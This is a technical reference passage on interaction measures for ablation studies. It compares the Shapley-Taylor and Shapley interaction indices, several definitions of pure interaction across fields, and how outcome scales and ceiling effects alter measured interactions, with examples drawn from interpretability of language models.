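With n = 10 components, the full-system contrast is one of the 256 contrasts that enter the Shapley-Taylor index for a pair, and its weight is 2/(n(n − 1)), or about 0.022. The contrast in the empty context has nine times that weight. For two of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, the weight on the full-system contrast is only about 0.0001.

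The difference between the two indices also has a continuous form, which explains the name "Taylor". Suppose an experimenter keeps each of the other components independently with probability p and records the expected contrast of i and j. At p = 0 this is the contrast in the empty context, and at p = 1 it is the full-system contrast. The Shapley interaction index averages the expected contrast evenly over p from 0 to 1, while the Shapley-Taylor index averages it with weight 2(1 − p), which falls from 2 to 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues derive this weight from a Taylor series, which approximates a function from its derivatives at one point, in this case the empty system. The single terms are the first derivatives at that point, and the pair terms make up the remainder.

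The emphasis on small contexts is a drawback when ablating a network. Averaged over orderings, only a third of the other components come before both i and j. With 144 heads, the Shapley-Taylor index would use contexts with an average of about 47 of the other 142 heads present. Many of these ablated models may be too damaged to do the task at all. If the output is equally bad in all four configurations, the contrast is close to zero, but the index still includes it in the average at full weight.

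### Two examples with three components

Dhamdhere and colleagues compare the two indices on a majority function, which with three components is the same as the panel of checkers, and on a sum with an added three-way product. In the second example, the outcome is

v = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃

where each x is 1 if the component is present and 0 if it is absent. Each component adds 1 on its own, and the system gains a further c when all three are present. With n = 3, the Shapley-Taylor weights are 2/3 with the third component absent and 1/3 with it present. The Shapley interaction index gives each case 1/2. For any pair:

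| Measure | Majority | Sum with triple product |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast with the third component present (full system) | −1 | c |
| Contrast with the third component absent | +1 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 1/3 | c/3 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0 | c/2 |

In the triple product, the Shapley-Taylor terms match the formula, since each single term is 1 and the three pairs share c equally. The Shapley interaction indices add up to 3c/2, which is more than the interaction they are meant to describe. For a product of n components with no other terms, they add up to n/2, although the outcome is 1. Full-system contrasts overcount even more, because each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs has a contrast of 1. With ten components, their sum counts one joint effect 45 times.

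Dhamdhere and colleagues also consider repairing the Shapley interaction index by defining each component's main effect as its Shapley value minus half the sum of its pair indices. They state the result as 1 − c/3 and point out that it turns negative when c exceeds 3, even though every component helps. Their definition in fact gives (1 + c/3) − c/2 = 1 − c/6, so their objection still holds, but the main effect turns negative only when c exceeds 6.

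Their case against the Shapley interaction index on the majority function is weaker. They call its value of zero unexpected, since no checker can achieve anything alone. But by its axioms, the index is the Shapley value of i when j is always present, minus the Shapley value of i when j is always absent. A and C form an OR pair if B is present and an AND pair if B is absent, and each has a Shapley value of 1/2 in both cases. A's average contribution is therefore the same with and without B, so zero is the correct difference. A reader who took it to mean that A and B do not interact would still be wrong, whether C is present or absent.

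The Shapley-Taylor value is no better as a guide to removals. Suppose ten checkers review the answer, and the system needs some fixed number of approvals between two and ten. No checker can release the answer alone, so all the single terms are zero, and efficiency and symmetry give each of the 45 pairs an index of 1/45. It makes no difference how many approvals the system needs. The full-system contrast does distinguish the cases:

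- If two approvals are enough, removing any two checkers changes nothing, and the contrast is 0.
- If the system needs nine, it survives one removal but not two, and the contrast is −1.
- If it needs all ten, one removal is already fatal, and the contrast is +1.

### When the measures agree

With only two components, the only context is the empty one, so any weighted average over contexts equals the single value in that context. The interaction in the bearing data is therefore 80 by all three measures.

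In larger systems, the measures agree when no set of three or more components has a joint effect of its own, meaning that the Möbius coefficient a(T) is zero for every such set T. The contrast of a pair is then a(ij) in every context, so all the averages equal a(ij). For the measures to agree on one particular pair, a(T) only needs to be zero for the larger sets that contain both members of the pair.

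Disagreement between the measures is evidence of a higher-order interaction. Agreement is weaker evidence that there is none, because different higher-order effects can cancel. A simple check that requires neither index is to measure the same pair's contrast in two contexts. If the two contrasts differ by more than measurement error, other components affect the interaction.

### Names and formulas in recent papers

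The Shapley interaction index (SII) and the Shapley-Taylor index are easy to confuse because their names are similar, and at least one recent paper treats them as the same index. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) fits a compact approximation to a model to compute interactions without evaluating all 2ⁿ subsets of n components. Its appendix refers to "The pairwise Shapley–Taylor (or SII) interaction index", but the weights it gives are t!(n − 2 − t)!/(n − 1)!, where t is the number of other components present, and these belong only to the Shapley interaction index. With ten components, the correct Shapley-Taylor weight would be 1.8 times as large in the empty context and one fifth as large in the full-system context.

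The slip does not undermine that paper's accuracy results, because Heidari and colleagues test their pairwise values on real data against exact Shapley interaction indices. But it could mislead anyone who relies on the label and expects the pair terms to satisfy efficiency. *TN-SHAP-G*, a companion paper by two of the same researchers (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026), distinguishes the two indices correctly. It defines the Shapley interaction index with the same weights under its own name, and treats the two indices as different weightings of one underlying derivative.

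The survey by Sarpong and Commey could lead a reader to a different error. It gives one general formula for Shapley-Taylor terms of every size, with unspecified weights that generalise Shapley's, but does not mention that terms below the highest order use only the empty context. A reader who used ordinary Shapley values for those lower-order terms would give 1/3 to each of the three checkers and another 1/3 to each of the three pairs. These add up to 2, but the system's outcome is 1.

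These three papers are too few to show how common such mistakes are. A reader can identify the index from the total weight given to contexts of each size, which is constant for the Shapley interaction index and falls steadily as the context grows for Shapley-Taylor.

### Removing components instead of adding them

The Shapley-Taylor index starts from an empty system, whereas an ablation study starts from a full one. The same index can describe removals if the outcome function is replaced by the loss from removing a set R:

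w(R) = v(N) − v(N without R)

The single terms are now w(i) − w(∅) = D_i, exactly the entries in an ablation table. The pair terms average the contrasts of w over sets R of components already removed. Counting losses reverses the sign of a contrast, as in the previous section, so each of these equals −Δ(S), where S contains the components still present apart from i and j. If r components have gone, t = n − 2 − r remain, so the weight on contexts of size t becomes

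2(n − 1 − r)/(n(n − 1)) = 2(t + 1)/(n(n − 1))

The weights have reversed along with the sign. With ten components, the full-system contrast now has a weight of 0.200 and the empty-context contrast has a weight of 0.022. Contexts close to the intact system dominate, which suits an ablation study much better.

In the bearing data, the pair term changes only in sign, because there is only one context. The terms are 3, 5 and +80 when we count additions, and 83, 85 and −80 when we count removals. Both sets sum to 88, the full difference between the old and new bearing. The weights also matter in the triple-product example, where each single term rises from 1 to 1 + c and each pair term changes from c/3 to −2c/3. The total is still 3(1 + c) − 3(2c/3) = 3 + c.

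For the three checkers, the addition and removal versions of the pair term both equal 1/3. The removal version is −[(2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(+1)] = 1/3. As with the two kinds of coefficient in the previous section, a positive value points to components that need each other when the index counts additions, and to substitutes when it counts removals. A Shapley-Taylor value is ambiguous unless the researcher states which of the two the index counts.

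The Shapley interaction index gives every context size the same total, so reversing the weights has no effect on it. Only its sign changes.

### Which question each one answers

Predicting the effect of removing two components from a working system requires the full-system contrast. Together with the single-removal effects, it gives the exact loss, since D_ij = D_i + D_j − contrast. For two of the three checkers, the contrast is −1, so the formula gives the correct loss of 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. Using the Shapley-Taylor index of 1/3 instead would give −1/3, wrongly implying that removing two checkers improves the system.

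The Shapley-Taylor index is better when the contrast in one context is unrepresentative of the others. In the previous section's example, where C hides the interaction between A and B, their full-system contrast is 0, but their Shapley-Taylor index is (2/3)(1) + (1/3)(0) = 2/3. The index is also the right tool for dividing a prediction among its inputs, because the terms must sum to the total.

Dhamdhere and colleagues used it that way on a network that scores film reviews for sentiment. They removed a word by replacing the numbers that represent it with zeros. Evaluating every subset of the words in a long sentence would take too long, so they first chose the most influential words with a different attribution method and measured interactions only among those. In a review saying that fans of the whodunit "won't be disappointed", the interaction between the negation and the word it modifies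 accounted for 0.778 of the total change in the score. In another review, "crisp" gained from its interaction with the opening word "A", which had almost no effect by itself. They explain that the network gave "crisp" more weight because it came at the start of the review.

Substitutes have a negative interaction when the features raise the outcome and a positive one when they lower it. In a model of house prices, Dhamdhere and colleagues found that most of the influential pairs were substitutes, which they attribute to correlated features. For houses predicted to be cheaper than average, the single terms were negative and the pair terms positive, so two features that each lowered the price lowered it by less together than the sum of their separate effects.

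Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, applied the pairwise Shapley-Taylor index to language and speech models to see whether the models' interactions follow known linguistic structures. In autoregressive models, which predict each word from those before it, the interactions correlated with how close two inputs were in the sentence's syntax. Both these models and masked models, which fill in hidden words, had non-additive interactions in idioms, whose meaning does not follow from the separate words. In speech models, the interactions were stronger where a neighbouring consonant was likely to affect the sound of a vowel or an approximant (such as "w" or "y").

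An average over contexts suits these questions. Singhvi and colleagues wanted to know whether a model treats two inputs as connected, and a single contrast could miss the connection if another word supplied the same information. A user cannot tell from their results what the model would produce if two particular words were removed from an otherwise complete sentence.

A cheaper compromise is to measure just two contexts. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, introduced a method called Archipelago, which has separate procedures for detecting interactions and for assigning credit to them. The detector measures a pair's contrast once with all the other features present and once with all of them at a neutral baseline. It then squares both contrasts and averages the squares. With simple on/off components, this is:

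detection score = ½ × [(contrast in the full system)² + (contrast in the empty context)²]

Squaring prevents contrasts with opposite signs from cancelling. The three checkers score ½(1 + 1) = 1 for every pair, although their Shapley interaction index is zero. Squaring also removes the sign, so an AND pair and an OR pair get the same score. An experimenter can use the score to detect that a pair interacts, but has to look at the two unsquared contrasts to find out how.

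Tsang and colleagues chose the two contexts as a substitute for the average over all contexts, which takes too much computation. They assume that interactions rarely depend on a particular mixture of present and absent features. A panel of ten checkers that needs five approvals violates this assumption. Two approvals are too few when no other checker is present, and removing two checkers from the full panel leaves eight, which is still enough. Both contrasts are therefore zero for every pair, and the detector finds no interaction, even though any two checkers have a contrast of +1 when three others are present and −1 when four are.

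Archipelago assigns credit with a different quantity, v(ij) − v(∅), the effect of adding both features to the baseline. Tsang and colleagues argue that people find non-additivity hard to interpret as credit, giving the example of a review containing "bad" and "awful". Both words lower the sentiment score, but their contrast is positive because their effects overlap. If each word alone lowered the score by 3 from a baseline of 0, and the two together lowered it by 4, the contrast would be −4 + 3 + 3 + 0 = +2. Shapley-Taylor would therefore give the pair positive credit, whereas Archipelago gives it −4. The two numbers are compatible, since −4 is the words' combined effect and +2 is the difference between that effect and the sum of their separate effects, −6.

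## What makes an interaction pure

The words "bad" and "awful" interact, but each also lowers the sentiment score by itself. In some pairs, the only effect is the interaction, and researchers in several fields call such an interaction pure. They disagree about which single effects have to be zero, so a pair can be pure by one definition and not by another.

Dhamdhere and colleagues use "pure interaction" for an outcome that is zero unless every member of a set is present. For two components, this is the AND pair. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) defines a pure interaction effect as variance in the outcome that no smaller set of variables can explain. By this definition, the single components can explain most of the variance in an AND pair.

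### Three definitions

The definitions below need one more quantity besides the single-removal effect D_i. The single-addition effect is the change from adding i when neither component is present:

G_i = v(only i) − v(neither)

The context stays fixed throughout. Three kinds of purity are then possible. Their names are this reference's own labels, not standard terms.

- **Pure interaction on removal:** D_i and D_j are both zero, but removing both components changes the outcome.
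- **Pure interaction on addition:** G_i and G_j are both zero, but adding both components changes the outcome.
- **Pure interaction on average:** the average of D_i and G_i is zero, and so is the average of D_j and G_j, but the contrast is not zero.

The four idealised pairs from earlier compare as follows. The values for j are the same as those for i.

| Pair | D_i | G_i | Average of D_i and G_i | Contrast | Pure? |
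|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | No |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +1 | On addition |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | On removal |
| Exclusive-or | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | On average |

MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris give an everyday example of purity on removal, with many components instead of two. A classifier decides whether a long sentence is in French. Replacing any one word with a word from an English sentence makes almost no difference, but replacing all of them changes the answer.

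The sign of the contrast does not determine the kind of purity. Suppose a prompt contains the same misleading hint twice, and the model answers correctly only if both copies are deleted. Deleting either copy alone does not change the outcome, so the pair is pure on removal, like an OR pair. But deleting both raises the outcome from 0 to 1, so D_ij is −1 and the contrast is +1, as it is for an AND pair.

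### Why no pair fits two definitions

In the new notation, the contrast is:

contrast = D_i − G_i = D_j − G_j

No pair can meet two of the definitions. If one did, two of the three quantities D_i, G_i and their average would be zero, so the third would be zero too. The same holds for j. D_i = 0 means that v(both) = v(only j), D_j = 0 means that v(both) = v(only i), and G_i = 0 means that v(only i) = v(neither). All four outcomes would therefore be equal and the contrast would be zero, but every definition requires some outcome to change.

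Whether an interaction is pure depends on the reference configuration, so a claim of purity has to include it. In an OR pair, for example, removing one component has no effect when the experimenter starts with both, but adding one has an effect when the experimenter starts with neither.

If D_i is zero in this equation, G_i equals the contrast with its sign reversed. Adding a component can therefore reveal a hidden pair that removing it misses, because the effect of addition is as large as the interaction. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the consequence for patching experiments. Noising puts values from an altered prompt into a normal run, which corresponds to removal. Denoising puts normal values into a run on the altered prompt, which corresponds to addition. Noising one input at a time finds both inputs of an AND gate but neither input of an OR gate, and denoising does the reverse.

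*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) extends this result to whole circuits and calls additive combinations ADDER gates. Noising recovers complete AND and ADDER gates, and denoising recovers complete OR and ADDER gates. A minimal faithful circuit (one that reproduces the model's behaviour) needs every input of each AND gate but only one input of each OR gate. A minimal complete circuit needs every input of each OR gate but only one input of each AND gate.

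Exclusive-or pairs are visible from both directions, since D_i is −1 and G_i is +1, and an experimenter misses them only by averaging the two values. However, a search from both directions is guaranteed to find a pair only if the context is the same each time. Otherwise it can miss every pair, as it would in the earlier panel of ten checkers that needs five approvals.

### Functional ANOVA

Purity on average comes from the functional ANOVA, a version of the analysis of variance that splits a function into a constant, a term for each variable, a term for each pair and so on. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) states that, when the variables are independent, the split is unique if each term averages to zero over each of its own variables.

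In the ball bearing example, the average lifetime is 42 if all four configurations are equally common. Bearings with the new heat treatment average 63.5 and those without it average 20.5, so the term for heat treatment is +21.5 when it is present and −21.5 when it is absent. The term for osculation is +22.5 or −22.5. For a bearing with both changes, the constant and the single terms add up to 86, but the actual lifetime is 106, so the pair term is the remaining 20.

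The pair term is +20 when both changes are present or both are absent, and −20 when only one is present. Its size is a quarter of the contrast of 80. With equal frequencies, the pair term for any two on/off components has this pattern or its reverse, which is the pattern of an exclusive-or. Lengerich and colleagues show that AND and OR each consist of an exclusive-or plus single effects. The two interaction effects, which they call identical, have the same pattern and size but opposite signs. When both components are present, the pair term is +0.25 for AND and −0.25 for OR.

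Many statistical models fit single effects and pair effects side by side, and an analyst can move part of one into the other without changing any prediction. Two analysts could then report contradictory interactions for the same function. To prevent this, Lengerich and colleagues use an algorithm that subtracts the average from each row and column of a pair's table and adds it to the single effects. It repeats this until every row and column averages to zero.

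In this literature, "pure" describes a part of the outcome. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* calls the pair term the "pure two-way interaction effect" however large the single terms are. For the bearings, heat treatment and osculation therefore have a pure interaction effect, but they are not a pure pair because their average effects are 43 and 45. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) uses "pure" in another sense, to distinguish pure effects from partial and full effects. Higher-order interactions influence pure effects the least and full effects the most.

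### What changes when components are usually present

The calculation above gave each component a probability of one half. If j is present with probability p, independently of i, the average effect of i becomes:

average effect of i = p × D_i + (1 − p) × G_i = G_i + p × contrast

At p = 0 the average effect is the single-addition effect, and at p = 1 it is the single-removal effect. The three definitions of purity therefore require the average effect to be zero at p = 0, p = ½ and p = 1 respectively. For an exclusive-or pair, the average effect is 1 − 2p. It is zero at p = ½, but at p = 0.9 it is −0.8, so neither component appears to have no effect.

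*Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) notes that a product such as x₁x₂, which analysts often use to represent an interaction, is a pure interaction only if the two variables are uncorrelated and each has a mean of zero. A component coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent has a mean of p. The product of two such variables is an AND pair, which Dhamdhere and colleagues chose to represent pure interaction, but it is not pure by this criterion at any p above zero.

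The share of the variance that belongs to the interaction changes as well. For two independent components that are each present with probability p, the interaction contributes p²(1 − p)² × contrast² to the variance, and each single component contributes p(1 − p) × (average effect)². The interaction's share of the total is:

| Pair | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 82% | 33% | 5% |
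| OR | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| Exclusive-or | 22% | 100% | 22% |

The four outcomes stay the same along each row, but an OR pair looks almost additive if its components are usually absent and almost pure if they are usually present.

Lengerich and colleagues argue that the right probabilities are those of the real data. This works for a patient's age or a house's floor area, which vary in the population. It is harder to apply to an attention head, which is present every time the model runs. With p = 1 nothing varies, so there is no variance to divide, and any other value describes an experiment rather than the model's normal use. Some components do have a natural frequency. If an agent can reach an optional tool in 90% of its sessions, for example, p = 0.9 would be a sensible choice for that tool.

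Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, study features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a sum of a few features. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features, kept or removed each one at random, mostly with p = ½, and recorded the model's behaviour for 384 such subsets. They prove that the coefficient of a pair is p(1 − p) times its average contrast over the random contexts. On subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, all the interactions together accounted for a median of about 2% of the variance. This figure describes activations that lack about half of the selected features, so it does not show whether any pair is pure in the intact model.

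In the full panel of three checkers, every pair is pure on removal, yet at p = ½ every pair term is exactly zero because the contrasts of −1 and +1 cancel. The single-checker terms account for 75% of the variance and the three-way term for the other 25%.

The contrast and the functional ANOVA give the same number in one common case, when the experimenter uses resample ablation and draws the two replacements independently. MacLeod and colleagues define the interaction of two inputs as the part of the output that remains after subtracting the overall average and what each input explains by itself. They treat "absent" as an average over replacement values. With independent draws, the remainder is both the pairwise contrast and the functional ANOVA pair term at the original input.

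### Pure epistasis in genetics

Epistasis is the dependence of one gene variant's effect on variants elsewhere in the genome. Geneticists who call it pure use the averaged definition. *GAMETES* (Urbanowicz, Kiralis and colleagues, 2012) defines epistasis as pure when none of the interacting positions in the genome has an effect of its own on disease risk, averaged over the population.

One of their examples has the structure of an exclusive-or. A person inherits two copies of each genetic position, and the copies either match or differ. People have the disease if and only if their copies differ at exactly one of two positions. Both versions of each position are equally common, so the copies at each position differ in half the population. A doctor who knows whether the copies match at only one position learns nothing about the patient's risk, which is 50% either way.

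Now suppose that the rarer version makes up only 10% of copies at each position. At each position, the two copies then differ in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of people. Someone whose copies differ at the first position has an 82% risk of the disease, because they have it unless their copies also differ at the second. Everyone else has an 18% risk. The epistasis is therefore no longer pure, even though the biology is unchanged.

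Geneticists build this dependence into their simulations. *Detecting purely epistatic multi-locus interactions by an omnibus permutation test* computes the risk for each position from the frequencies of the versions at the other position. *HiSeeker*, which tests methods for finding interactions among three positions, uses the same disease model with and without single-position effects, which vanish when the rarer version has a frequency of 0.5.

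For groups of more than two positions, Urbanowicz and colleagues call pure epistasis strict if no smaller group of the positions predicts the disease, and nested if some smaller group interacts. The models in *An omnibus permutation test on ensembles of two-locus analyses* are pure, so testing one position at a time cannot find them, but the versions with three or four positions have two-position effects that can guide a search.

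The distinction also applies to ablation. A pairwise study would find the interaction among the three checkers, because removing any two of them blocks the answer. If instead any one of three components can do the whole job, removing one or two changes nothing, so every pairwise contrast in the full system is zero. This interaction is both pure and strict under removal, and only removing all three components would expose it. Urbanowicz and colleagues generate pure and strict models because such models are the worst case for a detection method.

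### Pure interaction in epidemiology

*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) uses "pure interaction" with a different meaning, for cases where an exposure has "no effect whatsoever in one subgroup" but does have an effect in another. Its example is a set of variants on chromosome 15 that seem to raise the risk of lung cancer only in smokers. Such an interaction does not depend on the scale of measurement, since an effect of zero stays zero on any scale.

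This definition applies to one component at a time. For i, it requires exactly one of D_i and G_i to be zero, and it places no condition on j. Smoking also causes lung cancer in people without the variants, so the example would not be pure on addition. AND and OR pairs both qualify under the epidemiological definition. The exclusive-or pair does not, because each component has an effect in both conditions, with opposite signs. A geneticist would offer this pair as the model of a pure interaction, but VanderWeele and Knol call it a qualitative or crossover interaction and treat pure interaction as the limiting case of that type.

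The tutorial also describes a stricter pattern, epistatic interaction, in which a particular person gets the disease if and only if both exposures are present. This is purity on addition in one individual. Epidemiologists cannot observe the same person under all four combinations of exposure, but they can infer that such people exist if the risk under both exposures exceeds the sum of the risks under the other three combinations. Anyone else who gets the disease under both exposures would also get it under at least one of the other combinations, and so would already be counted in that sum.

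VanderWeele and Knol apply this reasoning to diarrhoeal disease. Relative to people with neither infection, the risk was 2.63 times as high with rotavirus alone, 1.13 times with the parasite *Giardia* alone, and 10.72 times with both. The risk with both is greater than the sum of the other three figures, which is 4.76 including 1 for no infection. If nothing else explains the differences between the groups, some people fell ill only because they had both infections. The population is still not pure on addition, because rotavirus alone more than doubled the risk. An experimenter with a language model can run each prompt in all four configurations and so does not need this inference.

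### "Pure" in mediation analysis

Mediation analysis estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. *Causation, mediation and explanation*, a review of a book by VanderWeele, lists four parts of a total effect: the controlled direct effect, the reference interaction, the mediated interaction and the pure indirect effect. The pure indirect effect is due to mediation alone, so "pure" here means free of interaction, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning in "pure interaction".

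The term "pure" can cause confusion in studies of model internals, because activation patching borrows from mediation analysis, which uses the word differently. For a component and its bypass, the pure indirect effect is the change from giving the component its normal values while the bypass keeps those from the altered prompt. This is the component's G_i, so a large pure indirect effect rules out purity on addition. The total indirect effect is the same change measured with the bypass at its normal values. It equals D_i, and the difference between the two effects is the contrast.

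### Cases that do not fit neatly

Often one component matters only when a second is present, but the second matters regardless. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) reports a close example in a task where the model names the recipient of a gift. One group of attention heads, the primary name movers, promotes the right name, and another group, the negative name movers, suppresses it. The outcome is the margin of the right name over the wrong one. Under mean ablation, removing the primary heads lowered the margin by about 0.304, and removing the negative heads raised it by 2.270. Once the primary heads were gone, removing the negative heads barely raised the margin.

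Treating that remaining boost as zero gives a contrast of about −2.27 and implies that the primary heads contribute about 0.30 + 2.27 = 2.57 to the margin when the negative heads are absent. The negative heads come close to the epidemiological definition, since they have little effect without the primary heads. The pair is not pure on removal, because D is far from zero for the negative heads. It is not pure on addition either, because the primary heads work very well without the negative ones, so "one-sided" would describe the pair more clearly than "pure".

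Another difficulty is that measured effects are seldom exactly zero. For the same task in GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that removing three primary heads together lowered the margin by only 0.28, from 2.57, while removing them along with their backups lowered it by 1.30. The smaller loss is still 11% of the original margin. The same difficulty arises when the bearings are added, with separate gains of 3 and 5 and a joint gain of 88. An engineer might reasonably call that interaction pure for practical purposes, but it does not meet the exact definition.

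A pair can also look pure only because of a third component. Suppose an agent has three identical search tools, A, B and C, and each can process half a batch of documents before a deadline. The outcome is the share of the batch the agent finishes.

| Context | v(both) | v(only A) | v(only B) | v(neither) | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C present | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| C absent | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

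With C present, there is one tool to spare. Removing A or B alone changes nothing, but removing both loses half the batch, so the pair is pure on removal. Without C, the effects of removing A and B are exactly additive. The apparent purity comes from the spare capacity that C provides, not from any special relationship between A and B. An experimenter who reports the pair as pure should name the components that stayed in place.

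### A criterion for ablation studies

Ablation studies start from a working system, so purity on removal is usually the relevant kind. A usable criterion replaces exact zeros with a margin m, the largest change in the outcome that the experimenter is willing to ignore. A pair counts as pure on removal in a stated context if:

- D_i and D_j both lie between −m and +m, and
- the contrast lies outside that range.

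The margin has the same units as the outcome, and the experimenter should fix it before looking at the results. It should reflect a practical judgement, such as that a simpler agent is worth a loss of two percentage points. An estimate of D_i near zero does not show that D_i is within the margin if the estimate's sampling error extends beyond it.

When the contrast is only just outside the margin, the criterion can pass a pair whose joint effect is negligible. Suppose m is 2 points, each single removal lowers the score by 1.9 points and the joint removal lowers it by 1.5. The contrast is 1.9 + 1.9 − 1.5 = 2.3, so the pair passes, although the joint loss is within the margin. Reporting D_ij as well reveals such cases. A contrast above 3m in magnitude rules them out, because the contrast cannot exceed 3m if the two single effects and the joint effect are each at most m.

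Any margin below 1 works for the OR pair, and a margin below one third also meets the stricter condition. MLP1 and MLP2, which Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured in the Greater-Than circuit, fail at every margin. Neither layer replaces what the other contributes, and both single losses are larger in magnitude than the contrast. A margin wide enough to ignore the losses would therefore also ignore the interaction.

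## Additivity depends on the outcome scale and on averaging over prompts

Whether two components interact can depend on the scale used to measure the outcome. Suppose a model passes a test on 80% of prompts with both components present, on 40% with either one alone and on 20% with neither. In probability, the interaction contrast is 0.80 − 0.40 − 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.20. But each component doubles the pass rate whether or not the other is present, and doubling a probability always adds log 2 to its logarithm, so the contrast in log probability is zero.

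A third common scale is log odds, the natural logarithm of the pass rate divided by the failure rate. Here the odds of passing are 4 with both components, 2/3 with either one and 1/4 with neither, so the contrast is ln(4) − 2 ln(2/3) + ln(1/4) = 0.81. The table adds a stronger system, which passes 95% of prompts when complete:

| System | v(both) | v(only i) | v(only j) | v(neither) | Contrast in probability | In log probability | In log odds |
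|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% system | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0 | +0.81 |
| 95% system | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.15 | −0.30 | +0.17 |

In the 95% system, the sign of the interaction depends on the scale. A component raises the pass rate by 30 points when the other is absent but by only 15 when it is present, so the two look like partial substitutes. The same component raises the odds of passing from 1 to 4 when the other is absent and from 4 to 19 when it is present. These are increases of 4 and 4.75 times, so on the odds scale the components slightly strengthen each other.

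These figures are all correct, but "the effects add" is an incomplete statement without a scale. VanderWeele and Knol point out that when two causes both affect a risk, they must interact on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. Reporting an interaction without naming the scale therefore tells readers little more than that both causes have an effect.

### Arguments for each scale

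Epidemiologists call the four-term difference in risks the interaction contrast, and VanderWeele and Knol illustrate it with data on lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% for those exposed only to asbestos, 0.95% for those who only smoked and 4.50% for those with both exposures. The contrast is +2.99 percentage points, or about 30 more cases per 1,000 people with both exposures than if the two increases in risk were additive. On the multiplicative scale the interaction is negative, because asbestos multiplied the risk by 6.1 in non-smokers but by only 4.7 in smokers.

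A health agency that can remove asbestos from only some homes should start with the smokers' homes. If the exposure causes the difference in risk, removing it prevents 355 cases per 10,000 smokers and 56 per 10,000 non-smokers, even though exposure multiplies the risk by more among non-smokers. Similarly, an engineer who wants to drop two modules from an agent and needs to know how many more tasks will fail should use differences in failure rates rather than ratios.

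Log probability suits a process in which several independent stages must all succeed. In another example from VanderWeele and Knol, a disease develops only after two stages, each with a baseline probability of 1%. One genetic factor raises the probability of the first stage to 2%, and another raises the probability of the second to 5%. The risk of disease is 0.01% with neither factor, 0.02% or 0.05% with one, and 0.10% with both. The contrast is +0.04 percentage points in probability and zero in log probability. Zero describes the mechanism better because neither factor alters what the other does to its own stage. *Annual Research Review*, an article on how neurodevelopmental disorders emerge, prefers the multiplicative scale for this reason. In its model, early risk factors create a vulnerable group and later factors act on that group.

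Geneticists who study fitness often use the same null hypothesis. If one mutation leaves an organism with 80% of normal fitness and another leaves it with 50%, they expect 40% when both are present and call any departure from that epistasis. Under an additive null, they would expect 30%. A task in which an agent has to find the right file and then edit it correctly has a similar structure. If a search tool affects only the finding and a test runner affects only the editing, their effects on the pass rate multiply.

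A pair that is additive in log pass rate is generally not additive in log failure rate. In the 80% system, adding one component when both are absent cuts failures by a quarter, from 80% to 60%, while adding it when the other is present cuts them by two thirds, from 60% to 20%. Failure rates, rather than pass rates, multiply when a system has several independent chances to succeed and fails only if all of them fail. The experimenter therefore needs some idea of the mechanism before choosing between the two scales.

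Log odds treat success and failure symmetrically, since exchanging them only reverses the sign. When a language model chooses between two answers, the log odds of one against the other equal the difference between their logits. Because the model sums the outputs of its attention heads and MLP layers, two components that supply separate evidence for an answer might have roughly additive effects on this scale. But later layers can respond non-linearly to the sum, so additivity in log odds remains a hypothesis to test.

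VanderWeele and Knol suspect that epidemiologists mostly report multiplicative interactions because logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them automatically. They cite a review of 75 studies, only one of which reported an additive measure. They advise reporting both measures and, where possible, the risks themselves. An ablation study can follow this advice by reporting all four rates, so that readers can calculate the contrast on any scale.

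### Floors and ceilings

A bounded score can create an interaction between components whose underlying effects add. Suppose each of two components contributes 30 points to a model's ability, and a test records that ability as a score but cannot go above 100. The difficulty of the test determines the score with neither component:

| Test | v(neither) | v(only i) and v(only j) | Ability with both | v(both) | Contrast |
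|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 30 | 60 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Medium | 50 | 80 | 110 | 100 | −10 |
| Easy | 70 | 100 | 130 | 100 | −30 |

The pair is pure on removal on the easy test, because either component is enough for a perfect score, but additive on the hard test. A floor distorts the contrast in the opposite direction. In the earlier multiple-choice example, a guessing rate of 25% produced a contrast of +10.

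Rescaling the scores cannot undo a ceiling, because abilities of 100, 110 and 130 all give the same score. Avoiding the ceiling requires a harder test or a graded outcome such as the logit difference. Converting the scores to log odds does not help, since the log odds of a perfect score are infinite. Just below the ceiling, log odds magnify small differences. Going from 99% to 99.9%, which on 1,000 prompts means going from ten failures to one, adds 2.31 to the log odds, slightly more than going from 50% to 90%.

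Whether a ceiling effect counts as an artefact depends on the question. If someone needs the model to do only the easy task, one of the two components is unnecessary. The result is misleading if a researcher infers from it that the two components perform the same function.

### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

Psychologists have long faced this problem, because they usually measure one quantity to learn about another. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considers a memory experiment in which recall falls faster over time in one condition than in another. The experimenter wants to conclude that forgetting is faster in that condition. But recall probability is only an indicator of the information stored in memory, and theories usually specify only that more information gives a higher probability of recall. Loftus draws four curves that fit this description.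 The difference in forgetting remains with two of them, disappears with one, and reverses with the other.

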